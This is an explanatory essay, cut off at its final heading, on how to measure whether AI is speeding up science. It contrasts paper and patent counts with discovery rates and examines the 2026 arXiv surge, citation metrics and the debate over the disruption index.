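# What counts as scientific acceleration: output counts versus discovery rates

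## What it means for research to speed up

Scientific acceleration is an increase in the pace at which research adds to knowledge. Economists and science agencies have argued about that pace for decades, mostly because they feared it was falling. Now that AI systems can write code, draft papers, suggest hypotheses and prove theorems, governments and AI companies are asking how much these systems speed up research. Nobody can observe the pace of discovery directly, only what research produces, such as papers, patents, software and medicines. AI can multiply some of these much more easily than others.

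If AI lets a field publish 50% more papers, the field's science may have sped up, but the number of papers isn't enough to tell. A paper comes in the middle of a longer process, and AI may have changed only part of that process.

### From inputs to use

The inputs to research are people, money and computing power. They support activity, such as running experiments and writing code, which leads to outputs, chiefly papers and patents. Some outputs contain a validated discovery, meaning a result that has passed a check independent of its author's claim, such as replication by another laboratory, a clinical trial or computer verification of a proof. Some validated discoveries then reach downstream use, when companies, doctors or other researchers build on them.

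This chain is a simplification. A company can use a result it never publishes, and the next team can learn more from a failed experiment than from a successful paper. Still, every measure of research applies to some link of the chain, and it helps to know which. An output count is the number of things researchers produce, such as experiments, lines of code, papers or patents, regardless of their value. The discovery rate is the number of results per year that add something true and new to knowledge and meet a stated standard of importance.

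Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 10 of which contain a lasting discovery. Its researchers adopt AI tools, and a few years later they publish 1,500 papers a year, 11 of which contain one. Output has risen by 50% but the discovery rate by only 10%, so the field's research has sped up by a fifth as much as the paper count suggests. If the first 1,000 papers would have produced their 10 discoveries anyway, the other 500 produced one. Readers now have to get through about 136 papers per discovery, up from 100.

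Someone could also correctly say that science in the same field has slowed down. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) explains that when economists talk of a slowdown, they mean that research productivity, the progress made with a standard amount of money or labor, has fallen. If the invented field also grew from 500 researchers to 600, it now makes more discoveries each year, but the number per hundred researchers has fallen from 2 to 1.83.

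One reason to count papers, even if discoveries are what matter, is that lasting discoveries are too rare for yearly counts to show reliably whether the rate has changed. If they arrive independently at an average of 10 a year, about one year in four will bring fewer than 7 or more than 13 by chance. Telling an average of 11 from an average of 10, with a difference of two standard errors, would take about 84 years of records from before the change and another 84 from after it. By contrast, the jump from 1,000 papers a year to 1,500 is obvious within a year.

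The number of discoveries depends on what counts as a discovery. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) defines a discovery as new explanatory understanding of nature. By that standard, a model that correctly predicts how tightly a drug binds to a protein, without showing which molecular interactions are responsible, is a technical achievement but perhaps not a discovery. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) instead looks for research that is both highly novel and highly impactful, which a purely predictive model could well be. A broader standard would include any advance in public knowledge, even a slightly faster version of a known algorithm. AI tools are good at prediction and small optimizations, so a field could show a large speed-up by the broad standard and hardly any by the explanatory one, even if both counts were accurate.

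*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) considers the claim that AI is producing more papers. It distinguishes between the flow of papers, AI-influenced wording, authors' disclosures of AI use, AI's real part in the research, and the value of the resulting knowledge, and warns that these "may move at different rates". A count of new papers is good evidence about the workload of readers and moderators, but evidence about the value of the knowledge has to come from correctness, novelty, robustness, reuse and explanatory gain. Researchers have to gather that evidence over years and field by field.

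### Three meanings of acceleration

Even people who agree to count lasting discoveries can mean different things by "acceleration". The table shows the invented field over six years, with AI tools introduced in year 3.

| Discoveries per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| One-off rise in level | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 65 |
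| Lasting rise in yearly rate | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 64 |
| Rate that keeps rising | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 70 |

A one-off rise in the discovery rate happens when a new tool clears a backlog. The field gains, say, five extra discoveries, but then returns to its earlier pace. With a lasting rise, the field settles at a higher pace. When the rate keeps rising, the field makes more discoveries each year than the year before.

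In year 3 the backlog looks like the biggest success, and the lasting rise can't be distinguished from the rate that keeps rising until year 4. The lasting rise doesn't produce more total discoveries than the one-off rise until year 8. So an observer with only one year of data after a tool arrives can say little more than that something went up.

A one-off rise can also last long enough to be mistaken for a permanent one. Say the invented field is medical, all 10 of its yearly discoveries become treatments, and each takes 12 years to reach patients. AI then cuts the wait to six years for every new discovery. For the first six years, patients still get 10 new treatments a year. For the next six, they get 20, because treatments discovered after the change arrive alongside those discovered before it. Once all the earlier discoveries have reached patients, the number returns to 10. Patients have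 gained a great deal, since every new treatment now reaches them six years sooner, but the field never made more than 10 discoveries a year.

Economists usually measure growth in percentages, which adds a further confusion. A stock of knowledge that grows by a steady 10% a year goes 100, 110, 121, 133. The amount added each year rises, so growth is accelerating in absolute terms but not in percentage terms. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, call growth superexponential when the percentage itself rises. They give the example of a population of robots that build robots, doubling in the first year, tripling in the second, and so on. One robot becomes 2, then 6, then 24, where steady doubling would give 2, 4, 8. A claim of acceleration should specify absolute or percentage growth, because otherwise people who agree on the numbers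 can still disagree about whether anything sped up.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes several possibilities. AI might raise the growth rate only by letting scientists use more computing power. It might be an "invention of a method of invention", a tool for making discoveries in general, which would lastingly speed up productivity growth. Or it might reach recursive self-improvement, where AI models design, code or train their own successors. Evidence that scientists do their current tasks faster is consistent with all of these.

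### Targets that don't name a link

Governments have begun to promise acceleration, and their targets are ambiguous in the same ways. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a program to apply AI to American science. It aims to "double the productivity and impact" of the country's research within a decade. In the invented field, doubling productivity and impact could mean publishing 2,000 papers a year, making 20 discoveries a year, or making the same 10 discoveries with half as many researchers.

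The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, is more specific about which stages it wants to speed up. Its *Bio Genesis Mission* aims to double the pace of biomedical innovation, "from discovery to health impact", in five to ten years. But "pace" could mean twice as many treatments a year or half the wait for each. As the medical example showed, halving the wait doubles the yearly number only temporarily.

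In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the think tank IFP asks the Department of Energy to choose among its 26 challenges and set outcomes that Congress can check. One of the 26 already has fairly checkable outcomes, since its goal is to make nuclear reactor schedules twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. Someone could check in ten years whether that happened, but it is harder to say what would count as missing the mission's headline goal.

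The New Atlantis' *What Does “Scientific Progress” Mean, Anyway?* argues that science reforms are "shots in the dark" until reformers say what they mean by progress. That seems right, though a target needs both a clear idea of progress and a measure that tracks it.

### Five tests for a measure

A measure of research speed may not track what we care about. Counting articles assumes that each one contains the same amount of knowledge, as the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points out. Citations correct for the inequality between papers, but the OECD essay finds that they don't capture the breadth of knowledge either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) raises the question of whether the indicators that go up when scientists adopt AI capture the social value of research. A measure can also track the right thing but be nearly impossible to compute.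 The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) proposes to judge reform by whether researchers, a decade from now, can pursue vital questions that they could not pursue before. Many scientists would probably accept that goal, but the test doesn't show how to distinguish a 10% improvement from a 50% one.

The number of papers can rise without scientific progress. The invented field could go from 1,000 papers to 1,500 by splitting every second paper in two. AI can also inflate the count less deliberately. Journals publish few null results, the experiments that found no effect, so an AI system that learns from the published record will rate some failed ideas as promising and write them up again. Later systems then learn from those papers too. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes this as research being generated faster than it is corrected, and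 concludes that "acceleration is not automatically epistemic progress". The paper presents this as a position that still needs calibration, so it gives a reason to check for such inflation but doesn't estimate its size. Counts of discoveries can also inflate if the people who keep the list lower their standard of importance.

Codreanu and colleagues note that papers and patents appear some time after the work that went into them. Confirming a result takes longer, and putting it to use usually takes longer still. If it takes ten years to learn which results last, a count of lasting discoveries that is complete in 2026 describes the research of 2016, which was done without the AI tools of 2026.

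Measuring AI's effect on research output requires a baseline from before AI, which a count that began in 2025 lacks. Even a long record requires a guess at what would have happened without AI, and the result depends heavily on that guess. Suppose the invented field took four years to grow from 1,000 papers to 1,500. If it had already been growing by 5% a year, that trend would have taken it to about 1,216 papers, and the actual count is 23% higher. If it had been growing by 7% a year, the trend would have taken it to about 1,311, and the excess is only 14%. Nee and colleagues partly address this problem with a synthetic control. They blend the records of other fields so that the mixture closely matches mathematics in the years before 2026, then compare mathematics with the mixture afterwards. But AI may be lifting the other fields too, in which case the comparison measures only how much more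 mathematics has risen than they have and misses the part of AI's effect that all the fields share.

The last question is whether AI caused the change. A field can also grow because a funder doubled its budget, universities changed what they reward, or a new topic became fashionable. A good baseline rules out some of these explanations but can't by itself show that AI was the cause. Researchers need separate evidence for that, such as a rise that came when scientists started using the tools, or one that is largest in the tasks the tools do best.

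The tests conflict. Measures from early in the chain tend to have short lags and good baselines, but they are also the easiest to inflate. Downstream use is much harder to fake, but it appears late, when so many other things have changed that crediting AI is guesswork. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI companies' own research. It finds no single metric good enough and recommends several with different weaknesses.

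### When the field is AI itself

A wrong measure of progress can distort judgments more widely in AI research than in most fields, because faster discovery there could improve the AI systems that make the discoveries. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. They add that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen this loop. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating research might accelerate growth or leave the growth rate bounded, depending on how well research divides into parallel work.

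Only some of an AI laboratory's output feeds back into this loop. Papers that nobody builds on and code that is later thrown away don't improve the next model. Suppose the invented field is AI research and, much too simply, that its 10% gain in the pace of discovery compounds with each generation of models. After five generations, the pace would be 1.6 times what it was at the start. A forecaster who used the 50% rise in papers instead would get 7.6 times.

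## Counting papers and patents

A paper count measures how many manuscripts researchers finished and sent out, and its meaning depends on where they sent them. A journal's submissions include work it will reject, while the number of articles it publishes depends partly on how many reviewers it can find. Much of the recent evidence comes from preprint servers, websites where researchers post papers before peer review. The largest, arXiv, covers mathematics, physics, computer science and some neighboring fields. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards but don't referee them. Preprint counts therefore reflect what researchers are writing sooner than journal counts do, and with less filtering.

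### What raises a paper count

Faster writing raises the number of papers even if researchers discover nothing more. Suppose a laboratory gets ten results a year but has time to write up only six. If AI halves the writing time, it can publish all ten. Readers gain four results, but the laboratory presumably wrote up its best ones first, so the extra four are probably worth less than the average. Much of the help scientists get from AI is with writing. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.

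Researchers can also split one study into several papers, a practice known as salami slicing. When arXiv tightened its submission limits in October 2026, its staff complained of "salami papers" and "thin papers of narrow scope", as Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media. New entrants raise the count too, whether they are good researchers who used to post elsewhere or people who use a chatbot to write papers quickly.

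Larger author teams don't change the number of papers, but they do change the number of papers per researcher, which is how many studies measure productivity. Under full credit, every author of a paper gets one whole paper. Under fractional credit, the authors share it, so each of four authors gets a quarter. Here is what happens to four researchers who start by writing one paper each:

| What the four researchers do in a year | Papers | Full credit per researcher | Fractional credit per researcher |
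|---|---|---|---|
| Each writes one paper alone | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All four sign all four papers | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Each writes two papers alone | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Under full credit, productivity in the second row has quadrupled, although the group has written no extra papers. Fractional credit avoids this because the shares always add up to the number of papers. But it can be unfair to teams whose papers are bigger, since four people who spend a year on one ambitious study get a quarter of a paper each.

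### Do researchers who use AI write more?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) tested whether researchers post more papers once they start using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They collected preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on three servers: arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and the humanities. They used the wording of abstracts to infer which authors had used an LLM, building on a method that Liang et al. (2025) also used.

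The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They used word frequencies in the originals to estimate P, a sentence's probability in human text, and word frequencies in the rewrites to estimate Q, its probability in LLM text. They then treated each later abstract as a mixture, in which a sentence has probability (1 − α)P + αQ, and found the α between 0 and 1 that made its sentences most likely. They counted an abstract as LLM-assisted if its α was above 0.1, and an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first such preprint. They gave each author who never had a flagged paper a randomly drawn date, then compared how the monthly output of the two groups changed after their dates.

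LLM adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36.2% on arXiv (excluding the core AI fields), 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The rises were largest for the researchers who probably had the most to gain from help with English. They ranged from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests that much of the gain came from LLMs making writing easier, though they may also have helped with coding and analysis.

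I would be a mistake to read 36.2% as the amount by which an LLM speeds up a researcher.

Kusumegi and colleagues infer LLM adoption only from papers, so an author whose output jumps for some other reason, such as a new grant, has more chances to be flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written abstracts (an invented figure), an author with two papers would have about a 10% chance of being mislabeled an adopter, and one with ten papers about a 40% chance. The researchers acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity, and that they can't tell which co-author used the LLM. They also give each co-author full credit for a preprint, so larger teams could account for part of the rise.

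Their other main finding is that elaborate writing has stopped being a good sign of a paper's quality. They scored how complex each abstract's prose was, based on the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. These results don't show whether the average LLM-assisted paper is worse. They still matter for counting papers because moderators and editors used polish as a quick filter. One moderator quoted by the research institute Data & Society found that hollow papers can be impossible to spot without more careful reading.

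Hao, Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They analyzed 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. In physics, AI users received 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for non-users, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). Hao, Xu and colleagues also found that AI-assisted work covers a narrower range of topics.

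Hao and colleagues identified research that used AI by training a language model to recognize it from papers' titles and abstracts. In the preprint version, they list support vector machines and principal component analysis, both decades-old statistical techniques, among the most common AI methods. The threefold gap therefore mostly describes scientists who analyze data with machine learning, and is weak evidence of what happens when a chemist gets a chatbot subscription.

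The comparison also has a serious selection problem. Scientists with more money, data and students may be both more productive and more likely to try AI. Even without such differences, prolific scientists have more papers in which AI could appear. Suppose that 90 of 100 scientists write one paper a year and the other 10 write eleven, for an average of two. If AI is used in a few of their 200 papers, chosen at random, more than half of those AI papers will typically come from the ten prolific scientists, and the author of an AI paper will have written 6.5 papers on average. AI users would appear about three times as productive as everyone else even if AI had no effect on their output.

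Hao and colleagues tried to account for selection by comparing scientists with similar early careers. The gap remained, and they conclude that AI itself contributes to it. The comparison helps, but scientists with similar careers at 30 can have very different laboratories at 45. Larger author lists are a less likely explanation, since AI papers averaged 1.33 fewer authors than other papers.

### Looking for the extra papers

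If AI makes its users much more productive, the effect should eventually show up in whole fields. Brand looked for this effect in about 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of around 70,000 papers (*Where is the acceleration of science?*, 2026). The number of papers in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category, had more than quadrupled in recent years. Elsewhere Brand found at most a slight, recent acceleration, and suggested that the main effect of LLMs on open academic research so far might be more research about LLMs.

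The trend in output per author depended on how Brand divided the credit. Authors who had already posted on arXiv before 2020 were putting their names on clearly more papers a year, but their fractional output, which splits the credit for each paper among its authors, was flat. They were signing more papers because each paper had more authors, a pattern close to the second row of the table. Successive yearly cohorts of new authors, who might have been the keenest users of AI, were not becoming more productive either.

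The number of papers might also have stayed the same while each paper came to contain more. Brand counted figures, tables and, in mathematical papers, theorems and lemmas, and found no jump in any of them. Brand also had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs, reasoning that if authors were checking their work with AI before posting it, newer proofs should contain fewer of the mistakes that AI can catch. The comparison works even if GPT-5.4 makes mistakes, as long as it is equally accurate for every year. The error rate hadn't fallen, and if anything it rose in 2025. Some of the rise came from algebra mistakes, which an AI check should have caught easily. Brand doesn't blame LLMs for the errors and suspects that many authors weren't using them to check proofs.

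Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham got a similar result from growth rates in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*. Most growth rates had risen only modestly, and SSRN was the only clear case of acceleration. Machine-learning papers grew by 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026.

These results conflict less with those of Kusumegi and colleagues than they appear to. If a fifth of a field's authors adopted LLMs and each then wrote 36% more, the field's total would rise by only about 7%, which is hard to see in a series that was already growing. If part of the 36% came from authors joining more papers with more co-authors, the total would rise even less. I would read the results differently if Brand had found that fractional output rose among established authors, but it stayed flat.

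### The surge of 2026

Brand's checks of theorems and proofs use papers from before 2026, and the totals have since grown a great deal. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own count of submissions as 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, growing about 10% a year, and roughly doubled again over the next two, growing about 40% a year. Most of that speed-up is recent. Data & Society put the September 2025 figure at 26,000, so submissions grew by about 26% in the year to September 2025 and 55% in the year after.

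The growth has spread beyond AI research. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation group METR, found that monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. The monthly average for 2025 was 368, so submissions had been steady before roughly doubling in about half a year. METR warns that this figure can't be used as a measure of discoveries.

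The timing points to AI as a cause. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. That month, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some authors may not disclose their AI use, so 25% is better read as a minimum, but changing disclosure habits alone can hardly explain a sixfold rise in four months. The extra mathematics papers therefore arrived along with AI that was doing some of the research, and at least some of them contain real results.

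Paper submissions in theoretical high-energy physics have also surged. In *HEP-TH and AI* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit found that submissions over the summer were about a third higher than in earlier years, and that August submissions were 49% higher than the year before. After a quick scan of the August papers, Woit saw no sign of better or more interesting work, "rather the opposite", and thought the contrast with mathematics was dramatic. This is one critic's impression, and Woit has long had a low opinion of the field. Still, the two neighboring fields may be gaining quite different amounts of knowledge from their additional papers.

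Woit's numbers also show how using the wrong date can distort a count. In February, Woit's *Looks Like it is Happening…* reported 1,192 papers for December 2025 against 780 for December 2024, an apparent jump of 53%. The search had used the date each paper was last modified instead of the date it was first submitted. This always makes the latest months look unusually busy, because authors have had more time to revise older papers and so move them out of their original month. The jump reported in February was mostly an artifact, though by August there was a real rise of nearly that size.

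Journal submissions are also growing, but unevenly. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) found that journals with fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 received 81% more in the first quarter of 2026, while those with more than 1,500 received 20% more. The fastest-growing journals were also the least selective. This could reflect a surge in weak papers, but it could also reflect good papers moving from crowded journals. The 81% increase also adds few papers per journal because these journals started with so few submissions.

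Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and using up moderators' time. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to moderators' time instead of to how much science people are doing. The cap also makes submission counts harder to interpret, because a future slowdown could mean that researchers are writing less or only that the most prolific have hit the limit.

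### Patents

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. To get one, an applicant must convince an examiner that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, so a patent has passed a test that a preprint hasn't. But the examiner doesn't check whether the invention is important, and most patents are worth little. Patent counts also miss discoveries that nobody can patent, including most of mathematics, and inventions that companies prefer to keep secret.

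Companies file patents for reasons that have little to do with how much they invent. Hall and Ziedonis, in *The Patent Paradox Revisited* (2001), studied American semiconductor firms, whose patents per dollar of research spending roughly doubled in the decade after 1982. Managers in the industry didn't consider patents especially effective for protecting their inventions, but firms built up portfolios to bargain with, so that a rival who sued them could expect a countersuit. AI that drafts applications cheaply could set off a similar buildup, which would raise patent counts even if firms invented no more than before.

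One remedy is to weight each patent by the number of later patents that cite it. Trajtenberg tested this on CT scanners in *A Penny for Your Quotes* (1990), using independent estimates of how much each improvement was worth to users. Citation-weighted counts tracked that value, while raw counts tracked research spending. But citations take years to accumulate, so the method undervalues recent patents.

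Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), replaced citations with the text of the patents themselves. They looked for patents that differ from what came before and resemble what came after. Their score is

importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents.

The method gives extra weight to terms that were rare when the patent appeared. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became common. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its score is in the top 10% after adjusting for differences between years. Because patent texts go back to long before citations became routine, the method can trace breakthroughs back to the 19th century. But it compares each patent with those of the following ten years, so a patent filed in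 2026 won't have a full score until 2036. If applicants increasingly draft with the same few AI models, patents may also start to resemble each other for reasons unrelated to influence.

Stock prices provide a much faster estimate of a patent's value. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), measured how a company's share price moved in the few days after it received a patent, and estimated how much of the movement was due to the patent. They then scaled this amount up, because they put the chance of a patent succeeding at 56% and investors had already priced that in. Suppose patent news raises the value of a $10 billion company by 0.1%, or $10 million. That is only 44% of the patent's value, so the full value is $10 million ÷ 0.44, or about $23 million. If the company received two patents that day, each is assigned half of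 the total.

This method gives an estimate within days of the grant, but the grant usually comes two years or more after the application. It covers only companies with traded shares, and it measures value to the owner, so a patent that blocks a competitor can be valued highly while adding almost nothing to knowledge. None of the patent measures identifies AI's contribution. American courts require a human inventor, so patents name people even when an AI system did much of the work.

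*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely circulated paper, can't support any conclusion about AI because MIT has disavowed it. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper in late 2024. It described the introduction of an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists in a company's materials laboratory, and reported 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. Those figures would have been ideal for comparing output with use. In May 2025 MIT stated that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal from arXiv. The figures therefore aren't evidence that AI's effect shrinks on the way from materials to products, though that is plausible.

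## Measuring importance by citations and expert judgement

Researchers often weight papers, like patents, by their citations, the number of later works that reference them. Citations are some evidence of use, but people can fake them. Woelert (2026), in *Why Citations Are Moribund*, describes a cat named Larry Richardson whose Google Scholar profile had an h-index of 11 by 2024, meaning 11 papers with at least 11 citations each. Reese Richardson had made the profile to show how easily anyone can manipulate such figures. Eleven fake papers that each cite the same 11 other fake papers would be enough to produce that score, and a chatbot could write all 22 in an afternoon.

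Citation counts can inflate even when every citation is honest. If a field doubles its papers and each still has 40 references, the number of citations doubles too, and older papers collect more of them without becoming more important. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the median paper received 2 citations in its first five years in the 1980s and 9 by the 2000s. Comparing papers from the same year avoids this problem, but it still measures attention rather than importance. Scientists who use AI receive nearly five times as many citations as those who don't, but this could be because they work on popular topics.

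### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to distinguish work that replaces its predecessors from work that builds on them. The index uses the pattern of citations instead of their number.

To score a paper, take every work from the next five years that cites either the paper or something in its reference list. Some of these works cite the paper and none of its references, which suggests that their authors no longer needed the older research. Call their number nF and give each a value of +1. Others, nB of them, cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and get −1. The remaining nR works cite the references but not the paper, and get 0. The index is the average of all these values:

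CD = (nF − nB) ÷ (nF + nB + nR)

With 30, 50 and 20 works in the three groups, the index is (30 − 50) ÷ 100 = −0.2. If ten of the 30 works that cite only the paper had each also cited one of the paper's own references, the groups would be 20, 60 and 20. The index would then be −0.4, even though the paper, and perhaps everyone's opinion of it, would be the same. AI tools that search the literature and suggest references make adding one almost effortless, so they could lower scores across a whole field in this way.

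Even a correct disruption score doesn't measure a paper's quality. An early version of *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) compares two Nobel-winning papers. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it made rival models obsolete. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it made the theorems it used more valuable. A field full of papers like Kohn and Sham's would be making excellent progress even though its average score was negative.

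A paper that renames an old idea can also get a high disruption score if later authors cite it without knowing the original. Newig and thirteen co-authors argue that high scores in the social sciences often reflect relabeled ideas, missing citations and researchers ignoring other subfields, according to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026).

### The reported decline

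*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) made the index famous. It analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from six databases. The main results for papers came from Web of Science, a commercial database. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Average scores in the other fields also fell by more than 90%. Average patent scores fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the technology. The declines were steepest in the early years.

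Yet the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. Suppose that in the invented field, which produces 1,000 papers and 10 lasting discoveries a year, the discoveries are also the highly disruptive papers. If the field grows to 1,500 papers a year and still has 10 highly disruptive ones, their share falls from 1% to 0.67% and the average disruption score probably falls too, but the discovery rate doesn't change. Adding many competent but unadventurous papers written with AI would have the same effect. The number of high-scoring papers is therefore a more useful measure of acceleration than the average score.

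### Papers without recorded references

Database errors are also concentrated among the high scorers. If the database records no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing them, so nB and nR are both zero. The index becomes nF ÷ nF, which is 1 once any later work cites the paper. An obscure article whose reference list is missing from the database therefore gets the same score as a completely revolutionary paper.

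*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) reports that 972,161 papers in the Web of Science data have a disruptiveness score of exactly 1. A bug in plotting software left them out of the published histograms, though not out of the analysis. They are only 4.3% of the papers but add 0.043 to the average score. Park and colleagues have since put that average at 0.040, so the other papers must average about zero.

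Holst and colleagues checked whether these papers lacked references using SciSciNet, an open database, where 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had none on record. They looked up the originals of 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references. The share of records without references fell over the decades. When the team removed these records, the decline for papers disappeared and the decline for patents shrank. In a hypothetical example, if 30% of records lack references and score 1 in one decade, 5% do in a later one, and every other paper scores 0.02 in both decades, the average drops from 0.31 to 0.07 with no change in the science.

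In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that SciSciNet is mainly at fault. They matched most of the critics' sample to another database and found that a fifth of it wasn't research. It included millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and books from the Captain Underpants series, none of which would be expected to cite earlier research. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them. Park and colleagues also object to removing every paper without references, because some landmark papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, really have none.

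Park and colleagues' best evidence is a regression on the original data that includes their critics' correction, a separate term for papers without references. The predicted score still falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They equate this drop to the gap between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

The remaining decline is about a fifth of the original one, in which the averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so the comparison makes it sound larger than it is. The Nobel figure also casts doubt on the early averages, because it would mean that the average physical-science paper of 1945, at 0.36, was nearly three times as disruptive as the average Nobel-winning paper. This is hard to believe, even though the two averages cover different years, and missing references are the most likely explanation.

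*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on August 12, 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. VUB, the Brussels university that led the critique, still maintains that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. The critics say they reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis, but Funk told The Economist that they did it improperly. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because the licence didn't allow Park and colleagues to share all the data. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) does not take a side and concludes that researchers who study science should use open data.

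### Longer reference lists

Petersen and colleagues make a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect database. They rewrite the index as

CD = [(nF − nB) ÷ (nF + nB)] ÷ (1 + R), where R = nR ÷ (nF + nB).

The part in square brackets depends only on works that cite the paper and lies between −1 and 1. R has no upper limit. In the example with 30, 50 and 20 works, the bracket is −0.25 and R is 0.25, so the index is −0.2, as before. If the paper had also cited a famous article that 900 further works cite without citing the paper itself, nR would rise from 20 to 920, R would rise to 11.5, and the index would be −0.02.

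Longer reference lists therefore affect the index in two ways. When later papers cite more, some move from the first group to the second, which lowers the score. When the paper itself cites more, R grows and moves the score toward zero, whether it was positive or negative. Since the early averages were well above zero, both effects would have lowered them. Petersen and colleagues report that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

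By their approximation, publishing more papers doesn't change the index by itself, because nR and nF + nB grow in proportion. In the surge of 2026, doubling submissions should therefore leave the average about the same, but doubling the references per paper would change it.

Park and colleagues had tried to correct for longer reference lists, for example by subtracting the paper's number of references from nR. Petersen and colleagues reply that this hardly helps. In the example, subtracting 40 references would lower nR from 920 to 880 and leave the index at −0.02. They also compared ordinary articles in the journal *PNAS* with its longer "PNAS Plus" articles, which differed mainly in length, and found evidence that longer lists lower scores. They then analyzed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the length of reference lists. The trend in scores over those two decades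 was tiny, and from 2005 scores rose slightly.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, point out that this period comes after the steepest part of the decline. They also object that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with fewer than 10 references, which may include some of the most disruptive ones. The first point is correct, but it implies that the decline happened mostly before 1990, which makes it poor evidence about the state of science today.

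### What remains of the decline

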